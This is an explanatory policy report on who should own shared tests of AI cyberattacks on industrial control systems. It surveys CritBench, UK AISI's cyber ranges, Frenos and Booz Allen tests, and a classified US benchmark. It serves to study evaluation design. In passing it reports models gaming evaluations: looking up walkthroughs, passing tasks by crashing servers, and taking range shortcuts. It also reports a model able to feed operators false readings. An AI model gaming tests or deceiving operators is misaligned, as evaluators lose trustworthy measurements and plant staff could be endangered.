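# Who should own and maintain shared tests of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

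## Industrial control systems, AI attack benchmarks and the case for sharing one

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and software that runs a physical process such as an electrical substation, a factory line or a water plant. ICS are part of operational technology (OT), which includes any hardware or software that monitors or controls physical equipment, from pipeline valves to the door locks of an office block. Engineers distinguish OT from information technology (IT), the ordinary computing used in offices. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), all sixteen sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure use OT.

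Governments and AI companies now test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done so since 2023. Most of these tests imitate office networks. The few that cover industrial systems belong to different bodies and follow different rules, so their scores can't be reliably compared. One remedy would be a single test that companies and governments share. It would need an owner, meaning a body with the authority to choose and change the tasks, grant access and release results.

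### What a control system does

In a plant that treats river water for a town, a sensor in the outlet pipe measures chlorine and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer. The controller compares the reading with a target set by engineers, works out a correction and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the dosing pump. The pump speeds up or slows down, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, each cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. A plant has many of these loops, and some are nested, so the target in one depends on a value from another.

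Staff monitor the process on operator screens, where they can also change targets and settings. The town's reservoirs and pumping stations may be miles away, so a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers their readings by radio, telephone line or satellite and lets staff run all the sites from one control room.

The plant also has an office, with billing, email and maintenance schedules on ordinary computers. Managers want production figures and suppliers want to service equipment from a distance, so the office network and the plant network usually connect somewhere. Older control systems ran in isolation on specialised hardware. Cheap standard networking has since replaced much of that hardware, and the isolation went with it. NIST advises operators to put a buffer zone between the two networks so that no traffic passes straight from one to the other. An intruder with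 a stolen office password therefore starts on the wrong side of the buffer. Getting across is one problem and doing something to the dosing pump is another. (An intruder using commercial AI models has already attempted the crossing at a Mexican water utility, as the industrial security company Dragos describes in *AI in the Breach* (2026).)

### Why skill against office networks does not settle the matter

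Part of the difference is that field devices exchange messages in protocols that office computers never use. Some of these protocols are proprietary, and models trained mostly on web data have seen comparatively little of them. In *CritBench*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's set of tests about digital substations, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) add that tests of office hacking tend to assume a computer that returns detailed error messages, which a model can learn from before trying again. Industrial environments often don't provide such messages.

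The age of OT also affects how hard it is to attack. NIST puts the working life of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT at ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. Old controllers may run operating systems that suppliers no longer patch, and many lack encryption, error logs or even passwords. This makes some of them easier to attack than a modern laptop, provided the attacker understands them.

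Someone stealing office data is finished once the files are copied, but an attacker on the water plant wants to physically change the water, which is easier with some knowledge of chemistry and hydraulics as well as computing. NIST notes that working out the physical effects of an event in OT often requires control specialists to talk to experts in the process itself. A model that can send a valid command to a pump may still be unable to identify which command would matter, or whether a separate safety system would step in.

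Finally, plants can't stop their processes on short notice. Operators often can't reboot a machine the way an office routinely would, and they must schedule outages days or weeks ahead, which delays fixes. For the same reason, no responsible evaluator can test an AI attacker on a working plant, so nearly all the evidence about what models can do has to come from replicas.

A result from 2026 shows how a test can confuse skill at attacking IT with skill at attacking OT. In April UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had failed to complete "Cooling Tower", the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. But the model had got stuck on the IT sections, and UK AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking OT. By May, Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in a further round of testing,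 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). When a model must pass the IT stage to reach the OT stage, its overall success rate is roughly the product of its success rates at the two stages, so a low overall rate does not show which stage it struggled with.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. One benchmark, CritBench, has 81 tasks, ranging from reading a substation's configuration files to changing the state of a simulated device. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack without touching real systems. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind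 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) states that the ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds on a range could therefore still fail against an alert utility.

A testbed is a laboratory installation, often with real industrial equipment, on which engineers can build and vary tests. For example, a testbed could be a bench with the same controller, pump and operator screen as the water plant. The live tasks in CritBench run against software that imitates a substation device using real protocol code, whereas a testbed would use the physical device.

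The harness is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory during a test, for example a program that turns a clumsy industrial protocol into a few simple functions. It can change scores a lot. Keppler and colleagues ran their tasks with and without such a tool layer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the study, scored 82.5% without it and 95.1% with it. Qwen3.5, a weaker model that anyone can download, scored 89.4% with it. Anyone who compared Qwen3.5's 89.4% with GPT-5.1's 82.5% without knowing about the harness would wrongly rank Qwen3.5 higher.

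Held-out tasks are tasks that testers keep from developers and the public so that models cannot train on them. They guard against contamination, which occurs when a model scores higher because it has already seen the tasks or their solutions. For example, a model that has read a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise may reproduce the answer without having the skill. NIST's evaluation programme AITE, which began in July 2026 with subjects such as genomics and quantum science, uses data that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

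Models can also find the answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), searched the test records of the US government's AI evaluation centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at NIST. They found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs for Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. Such cases made up at least 0.3% of the records.

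A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them. The Last Ones was approaching saturation by May 2026, when Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a systematic study of saturation, found that keeping test sets private had limited effect on it, while a benchmark's age and scale predicted it strongly. Private tasks keep models from raising their scores by training on the answers, but scores still rise as models become more capable.

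### A catalogue for checking coverage

A test can report its scores honestly and still leave out most of what attackers do. Test builders check for this with ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against industrial systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains it. The catalogue groups attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are their goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. MITRE already had a catalogue for office networks and built a separate industrial one because the goals differ. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS*, a notice from the water utilities' information-sharing body, mentions disrupting a process, destroying property and harming people. Two of the tactics have no real office counterpart: "Inhibit Response Function", which covers interfering with alarms and safeguards, and "Impair Process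 Control".

The version of 13 October 2026 has 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 18 types of equipment, according to MITRE's *Updates - October 2026*. CritBench shows how a coverage check works. It matches its task objectives to eight techniques, about a tenth of the current total, under four tactics. None fall under the two distinctively industrial tactics. These gaps are understandable in a first benchmark about one kind of substation, and a technique count is a crude measure because some techniques matter far more than others. But the check lets an owner see what a test leaves out before anyone relies on the score.

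### One shared test or several

One argument for a shared test is that it would make AI developers' results easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists nine benchmarks that its member firms cite in connection with cyber risk. Seven are cited by only one firm each, and none by more than three. A common benchmark would not currently be enough, because firms give their models different tools, which the Forum acknowledges makes results hard to compare between developers. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practice in AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

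Equipment is a second reason to share a test. An AI company can rent servers and build an imitation office on them, but it does not normally have a waterworks, or the controllers, software licences and process engineers that go with one. It also has little reason to buy all this for a test that it runs a few times a year. If a public body assembled the equipment once, every developer could test on the same plant, and no developer would control it. The saving would probably come mainly from not having several bodies each build a realistic water plant, since running a test costs little by comparison. UK AISI puts the cost of a full-length run on one of its ranges at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models.

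A shared test could also give release decisions a common basis. Most large developers have published thresholds at which a model's cyber ability calls for extra safeguards. These thresholds use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which each firm interprets for itself, and the Forum admits that this subjectivity may hinder comparable safety benchmarks. Government officials currently have no agreed number for comparing how dangerous different companies' models are to a water plant.

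Relying on a single shared test also carries risks. If its held-out tasks leaked, every developer's evidence would lose its value at once. A scoring error would affect every decision based on the results. The firms being tested might also gain influence over the test's owner. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from a Washington think tank, observes that a small number of private companies hold most of the technical expertise in AI. The owner of a shared test would probably have to borrow expertise from them.

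Shared tests also need variety. A chlorine pump and a protective relay in a substation have little in common except that a computer runs them, and the utilities themselves differ enormously. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports from a workshop with five sectors that gaps in money and staff exist within sectors as well as between them. One model plant, probably a well-funded one, would represent the rest poorly. The Frontier Model Forum holds that a single evaluation is unlikely to show whether an AI model has crossed a threshold and that developers should weigh several. For example, if Cooling Tower had been the only shared test in April 2026, officials would have had one failed run to go on, and that run revealed very little about industrial skill.

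Shared rules could provide much of the comparability without a shared set of tasks. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark specify in advance which tools a model may use and what is off limits. Judging by the CritBench figures, that alone would probably remove a lot of confusion. Several bodies could then write their own tasks under one rulebook. But rules cannot supply a physical plant, so the case for sharing is strongest for equipment and weakest for tasks.

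### The jobs that any arrangement must assign

"Who should own the test?" is really several questions, because one body need not do all the work.

- Choosing the tasks. Somebody decides which sectors and techniques to include and how hard to make them. A catalogue helps with coverage, but only people who know the plants can say whether a task resembles anything real.
- Hosting them. The task files, the simulated networks and any physical equipment need a secure home, and the host has to let models in without letting the tasks out.
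- Running the tests. Whoever does this picks the harness and the budget, and both move the score. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a study of UK AISI's ranges, found that performance kept rising as models received more computing power, with no plateau in sight. A low score may only mean a stingy budget.
- Judging the results. On one internal cyber benchmark, Hamin and Edelman found that at least 4.8% of the records showed a model passing by crashing the target server, when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. In an office test that is plainly cheating. In a plant, knocking out a controller could be the very harm that the test exists to measure, so the judges must settle beforehand what counts.
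- Releasing the results. The choices run from a public table to a classified memo, and the audience may be the developer alone, other agencies, or the utilities that would have to defend themselves.
- Updating. Models improve within months, and MITRE revised its industrial catalogue in both April and October 2026. Somebody needs the authority to retire a task, and the nerve to break the continuity of the scores when they do.
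- Paying. Construction is a single expense, while maintenance, staff and security go on for as long as anyone relies on the test.

As defined above, the owner chooses, updates and releases the tests and controls access to them. Other bodies could do the remaining work under contract or agreement.

### The public bodies concerned

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and it also protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes mostly voluntary technical standards and guidance. Within NIST, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026, and the AI Safety Institute before that) makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, including cybersecurity.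 The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that works with infrastructure operators and warns about flaws in industrial equipment. NSA, NIST and CISA all have roles in the classified cyber benchmark that Executive Order 14409 initiated in June 2026.

The Department of Energy is responsible for the energy sector's security and sponsors most of the national laboratories. Those laboratories, mostly federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) that contractors run for the government, have industrial equipment and the engineers who understand it. UK AISI, the only non-American body in the group, has an industrial range on which it has tested a succession of leading models. None of the American bodies has yet shown the same in public. As CSIS points out, no single US agency is responsible for hardening the country's systems against attack,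 and the rules differ by sector. A shared test would have to accommodate those separate agencies and rules.

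## The industrial tests that exist and what they have measured

Few public tests of AI attacks on industrial systems exist, and most date from 2026. They differ in what the model has to attack, which may be a software imitation of one device, a description of a plant, a simulated network that leads to a control system, or real equipment. More realistic tests are usually run fewer times. The security company Frenos could run nearly 17,000 tests because its models only had to plan, while the consulting firm Booz Allen, which had models attack real controllers, reported on eight objectives.

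### Short tasks on a simulated substation

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology released CritBench in April 2026. It imitates digital substations, where devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. These devices include protective relays, which trip a circuit breaker when they sense a fault. The 81 tasks mainly test whether a model can work with IEC 61850, the international standard that governs most of this communication.

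In 30 tasks, the model has to read the files that describe a substation's equipment, for example to count the protection functions of a certain type or to notice that somebody has altered the configuration between two versions. In another 30, it has to find a particular device or an odd setting in recordings of network traffic. The harder ones require it to recognise the same device in two different kinds of traffic. The remaining 21 are live tasks in which the model connects to an imitation substation device and has to read or change its state.

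In each task, the model chooses a tool, receives the output and chooses again, until it submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A program then marks the result. For tasks involving files and recordings, it compares the answer with a stored one. If the task was to change a device's state, the program checks that state through a separate channel rather than relying on the model's report, so a model gets credit for opening a breaker only if the breaker has opened. Some tasks combine the two checks and award partial credit.

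Keppler and colleagues tested five models and averaged the scores from three runs. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 86.4% overall, followed by Qwen3.5 at 76.6%, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini at 75.4% and MiniMax M2.5, which anyone can download, at 74.9%. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the five, scored 43.3%.

Those totals do not show the large differences between types of task or the effect of CritLayer, the specialised tool layer. Each cell in the table gives a model's success rate without CritLayer, followed by its rate with it.

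| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% | 82.5% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% | 69.8% → 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% | 67.9% → 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% | 69.9% → 86.3% |
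| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% | 36.3% → 56.5% |

CritLayer helped most on the live tasks, where it more than tripled Qwen3.5's success rate. Without it, the models worked almost entirely through a general-purpose shell and often guessed commands wrong. Keppler and colleagues also saw models try to change read-only values and get stuck in loops when a tool returned something unfamiliar or failed silently. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have been in using the protocol. An attacker with some industrial knowledge could write a similar tool layer once and reuse it, so the scores with CritLayer are probably the better guide to risk.

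GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, scored 98.1% on live tasks, which leaves newer models almost no room to score higher.

The published totals don't quite agree. Keppler and colleagues report average success rates of 58.1% without CritLayer and 77.8% with it, but the five models' totals in the table average about 65% and 83%. An uneven mix of runs might explain the mismatch. Either way, GPT-5.1 comes first and the tools help a lot. Outsiders can notice the discrepancy only because the institute published its breakdown.

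CritBench's tasks are small (GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds and cost three cents), so a pass shows that a model can handle one piece of an attack. The imitation device also runs generic software, while a relay in the field runs its manufacturer's software, which has its own quirks. Keppler and colleagues plan to move some of the tasks onto real hardware for that reason.

### How precise a score from 81 tasks can be

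A score from 81 tasks would be imprecise even if every task were a perfect test of skill. The tasks are a sample of all the substation tasks that somebody could have written, and a different 81 would have produced a somewhat different score.

If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 50% pass rate on 81 tasks, that is √(0.25/81), or about 5.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the conventional 95% margin of about 11 points in either direction, so a model that scores 50% could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 39% to 61%.

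The margin of error narrows as scores approach 0% or 100%, and is about 7.5 points for GPT-5.1's overall 86.4%. But only 1.7 points separate Qwen3.5, GPT-5 mini and MiniMax M2.5, far too few to rank them. The margin is wider for smaller groups of tasks. For the 21 live tasks alone, it is about 21 points at a 50% pass rate, so GPT-5 nano's surprising lead over Qwen3.5 on live tasks without CritLayer (39.9% to 25.5%) may be luck.

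Running the same 81 tasks three times averages out the model's own randomness but adds no new tasks, so putting 243 into the formula would be a mistake. The tasks are also not fully independent. Several involve similar questions about similar files, and a model that misreads one will tend to misread the others, so the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives. However, because all five models took the same tasks, comparing two models task by task is more precise than comparing their totals.

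To halve the margin of error, a test's owner needs four times as many tasks, in this case 324. That number is realistic for questions about files and recordings, but much harder to reach when each task needs a physical plant.

### Plans for attacks

Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests by asking ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Each model received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a specific objective. In 2,520 of the tests, the model tried to construct a complete attack plan.

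Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Another three, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the strongest foreign model succeeded in 36.2% of its attempts and the strongest American model in 5.2%.

Sampling error can't account for a spread that large. If Frenos divided the attempts about evenly, each model made some 250, and the margin of error is at most about 6 points. The cause is less clear. General capability is a poor predictor here, since a foreign open-weight model beat three supposedly frontier models. Refusals are one possible explanation, because many developers train their models to turn down requests for help with attacks, and a refusal can lower the success rate just as a lack of skill would. The setup may also matter. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos,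 told Sabin that the researchers had guided the models with a relatively simple harness and that a more capable one could have helped the models. Outsiders can't test either explanation because Frenos did not name the models.

A high score on a planning test also doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack. A plan can depend on a password that no longer works or a device that doesn't respond to the command, and a planning test won't reveal the mistake. CritBench gives some idea of how large the gap between planning and execution can be. Without CritLayer, Qwen3.5 answered 80.5% of the questions about configuration files correctly but completed only 25.5% of the live tasks.

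Still, plans are worth measuring, because a person can carry them out. Thomas expects AI to help attackers who are already inside an industrial network map it quietly and look for weaknesses, without human hackers' limits on time and patience. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a separate report, which found that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against the kind of programmable controller that water utilities use. In such a case, the human supplies the access and the willingness to attack, so a test that requires the model to do everything alone would miss the danger.

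### Complete attacks on a simulated control system

In Cooling Tower, UK AISI's industrial range, the model works alone. It starts with a foothold inside an undefended network and has seven steps to complete, some of them in ordinary IT. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, more than 5,000 times what GPT-5.1 typically used for a CritBench task.

The most recent public results appear to be from May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, involved an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. Anyone who recorded only the model's name would have two contradictory results a few weeks apart.

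Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 60%.

The Cooling Tower results would be more useful if they included step counts. UK AISI publishes the average number of steps that each model completes on The Last Ones, its corporate range; in April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32. For Cooling Tower, the May announcement gives only the number of complete runs. A completion rate of 3 in 10 could come from a model that passes each of the seven steps about 84% of the time, or from one that easily passes the first six and usually fails the seventh. The difference would matter to a plant's engineers if the seventh step were the one that changes the physical process.

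The institute did not state in May whether the successful runs went through the industrial part of the range as its designers intended or found a way around it. This is a practical worry because models do find shortcuts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's newest range, which imitates the well-defended network of a commercial research company. A mistake in the range's router settings let a model reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The institute noticed this and reported it. In an industrial range, a similar mistake could let a model reach the end without understanding the plant, and the run would still count as a success.

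Despite its name, Zero Energy has no industrial part, so it adds no evidence on control systems, but its results are relevant to Cooling Tower. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Models this good at attacking office networks would probably not get stuck in the undefended IT sections of Cooling Tower, so a new round with them would reveal much more about industrial skill than the rounds in April and May did.

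### Complete attacks on real equipment

Booz Allen's test, which Pogorelec described in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), comes closest to a real plant. The firm set up an isolated testbed representing a factory in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The testbed had hundreds of IT and OT devices arranged in layered zones, as they would be at a working site. These included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm.

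The models received only the boundaries of the network, with no engineering documents, code or advice about OT. They met all eight of Booz Allen's attack objectives. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to break in from outside and start operating in the zone that holds the controllers. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before anything physical happened.

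Some of Booz Allen's observations bear directly on whether models have industrial skill, which the Cooling Tower results leave unclear. One model identified a protective relay as critical to safety. Another found that a single gateway had live connections to 14 industrial devices, and that it could command controllers while showing the operators false readings. When a model edited the wrong version of an operator screen and nothing changed, it investigated, found the right version and edited that successfully.

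The equipment also blocked some actions in ways that a simulation might have left out. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. A simulated controller rejects a command only if its programmer included that behavior. The main argument for testing on real hardware is that it can have both obstacles and weaknesses that a programmer would not think to include.

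Even if the eight objectives were independent trials, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 63%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. They weren't independent, since all eight involved one plant that one firm had configured. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A factory that had changed its passwords would have been harder to attack, but many real sites haven't changed theirs, so it's difficult to say whether the testbed was too easy.

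In other ongoing research with physical equipment, Anthropic has supplied Claude, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has provided the expertise and the cyber-physical test environment.

### Why nobody can combine the results

The best results were 98.1% on CritBench's live tasks, about 90% on the Frenos plans, 30% on Cooling Tower and 100% at Booz Allen. Averaging them to get a single measure of how well AI can attack infrastructure would give about 80%, but that figure would not correspond to any particular model or attack.

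The most obvious problem is that the tests have different targets. A model may pass on CritBench by changing one value on one simulated device, while Cooling Tower requires seven steps in a row. A model could get much better at long attacks without raising its CritBench score, and nobody has worked out how to convert a score on one test into a score on another.

The harnesses differ just as much. CritLayer alone added between 12.6 and 21.7 points to the models' totals on CritBench, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.1 and the three models behind it. Booz Allen found the same effect in a general hacking test. Of 18 models that tried to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap, as Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026). Token budgets also affect scores. UK AISI caps each attempt at its shorter, non-industrial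 tasks at 2.5 million tokens. It knows this understates what models can do, but a fixed cap keeps scores comparable from year to year. A company that wants to know the worst a model could do would sensibly allow a larger budget.

The tests also define success differently. Depending on the test, it may be a matching answer, a changed device, a convincing plan, a finished attack or an objective reached with human approval. A 2025 industrial hacking contest measured success by ranking. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI agent placed in the top ten, at a cost of €1.44. A ranking is useful for comparing an agent with human experts, but it also depends on who else entered.

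Some tests would score the same action in opposite ways. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a pilot project by Ho at Stanford University, tested four models on two simulated targets, one of them a water-treatment control system. Penetration testers are security professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission and are supposed to keep the plant running while they do it. Ho therefore measured whether models made useful progress while keeping the system available and managing operational risk. An agent that shut down the water supply would do badly on that measure but well on a test of how well it could attack.

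Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. A model that never reaches its objective could still knock out a pump along the way, and a test that records only success or failure would score the attempt as zero and miss the damage.

Differences in disclosure make the results harder to compare. Keppler and colleagues name their models and publish their code, so anyone can rerun CritBench with a different harness. UK AISI names the models and gives the number of attempts. Frenos withholds the names, so a developer can't learn from the study whether its own model was among the three that succeeded 90% of the time. Withholding names also rules out the simplest way of linking two tests, which is to find a model that has taken both, much as examination boards use a shared group of candidates to compare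 the difficulty of two exams. CritBench and Cooling Tower can't be linked this way either, because the five models in CritBench do not include Mythos Preview, the only model with a reported completion of Cooling Tower.

As a modest fix, each owner could run one or two agreed reference models with a standard harness, alongside whatever else it wanted to test. This would show which test was harder for the same attacker, although a substation and a factory would still not be equivalent.

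### What the tests cover

These tests cover three of the sixteen critical sectors (electricity, water and manufacturing), and each only thinly. The electricity tests include detailed substation tasks, but these begin with the attacker already connected to the device. For water, the evidence comes from plans and a small simulation. Booz Allen's factory test is the only entry in the table that uses real controllers and follows an attack from the perimeter to a physical movement, but it covers a single site.

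| Test | Reported by | Sector | Stages of attack | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench | Keppler and colleagues | Electricity (substations) | Exploring files, traffic and devices; changing a device's state | Simulated |
| Frenos study | Sabin | Industrial systems, including water treatment | Planning only | None; models worked from information about targets |
| Cooling Tower | AISI | Industrial control system, sector unspecified | Moving through office IT; attacking the control system | Simulated |
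| Booz Allen testbed | Pogorelec | Manufacturing | Breaching the perimeter; exploring; taking control; physical movement after human approval | Real controllers, motor drive, sensors and robotic arm |
| Stanford pilot | Ho | Water treatment, plus a web application | Finding weaknesses while keeping the system available | Simulated |

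## Ownership by security agencies: the classified US benchmark of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified US benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. Security officials build the benchmark, and the director of the NSA has the final say. Developers can volunteer their models for testing before release. The order is more specific about who takes part than about what the test should measure. Most public information about how the benchmark works in practice comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

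### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The order required them to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.

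Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also help choose "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access. The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company gives its partners the model a month before the public, the government could first see it two months before launch.

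The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), an earlier version had a 90-day window, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter window because developers could comply without delaying releases. A compulsory scheme might have been hard to defend anyway, since a Lawfare analysis published while the administration was still weighing the idea found it unclear what legal authority a president would have to force developers into vetting.

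The sentence that gives the NSA its special role is ambiguous. The order tells the three lead agencies to determine the threshold and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) takes this to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold, as do most commentators. Senator Ted Budd took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The grammar best supports a third reading, that the director sets the threshold, but then the order names nobody to apply it. The drafters probably intended the common reading.

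Even on that reading, the order assigns only some of the jobs that a shared test involves.

| Job | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Treasury, NSA and CISA, jointly |
| Hosting them | Nothing |
| Running the tests | Nothing |
| Judging the results | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| Releasing the results | To developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
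| Updating | The three leads "maintain" the process, with no schedule |
| Paying | No new money; the work depends on available appropriations |

### Where industrial systems come in

The benchmark clause does not mention industrial systems, and the tasks are classified, so the public can't tell whether they include attacks on substations and water plants or involve only office networks.

The order treats infrastructure operators mainly as recipients of help. Under Section 2, CISA must make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Operators can also join a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3 mentions critical infrastructure only in connection with trusted partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the infrastructure's security.

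The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not list operators of critical infrastructure. A water utility could therefore receive a covered model to scan its own software without learning how well the same model attacks water plants.

Although the Department of Energy is responsible for the energy sector's security, it is neither a lead agency nor a body that the leads must consult. It could still take part, since the order allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate". But an agency that takes part at the discretion of others can't insist that the benchmark include equipment such as a protective relay or a chlorine pump.

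### One model's path to designation

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March 2027 and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 May and to the public in June.

The developer must guess whether the model is worth submitting, because the threshold is classified. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework that the administration completed in August 2026 defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two criteria. The order does not specify which office the developer should contact or what evidence to bring.

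If the developer meant to keep the model for its own staff, it would have no planned release date from which to count back 30 days. The America First Policy Institute has proposed closing this gap by requiring disclosure of any system that reaches a state-of-the-art level on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.

The 30-day window applies to covered frontier models, but the government presumably has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. The order doesn't specify whether this first test counts toward the 30 days or happens beforehand, with no time limit. Officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which leaves little time for an earlier test.

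Somebody also has to decide where the model will run. If it stays on the developer's servers, the classified tasks have to go there too, and staff might be able to read them. If it moves to a government network, the developer has to hand over its most valuable property. The order calls for "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but does not specify where the model should run. Axios reports that the framework would keep models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and would limit employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that these are the developer's own employees.

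The order also doesn't specify who runs the test, which harness they use, how many attempts the model gets or whether its safety training stays in place. These choices could easily decide the result. On CritBench, adding a layer of industrial tools alone raised Qwen3.5's score from 69.8% to 89.4%. If the threshold were 80%, the model would reach it only with those tools.

Time could also be short, at least for tests on physical equipment. Engineers can copy a simulated network and run hundreds of attempts at once, but a physical test plant can host only one at a time. If each attempt took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, a plant running day and night without pausing to reset equipment could host at most 46 attempts in 30 days. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a dangerous model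 from a harmless one, but not to tell whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it.

Finally, the NSA director decides. The order sets no deadline, so the decision might not come by 1 May. The order doesn't require written reasons or offer an appeal, and under a standard closing clause it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, summed up the developer's position in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." If a developer refused early access, the NSA could presumably test the model after release, like any other customer.

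The label does not oblige the developer to do anything, so on paper the developer could release the model on 1 May whatever the result. The order also gives no criteria for deciding who counts as a trusted partner. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The answer would affect Britain, whose own institute tests many of the same models.

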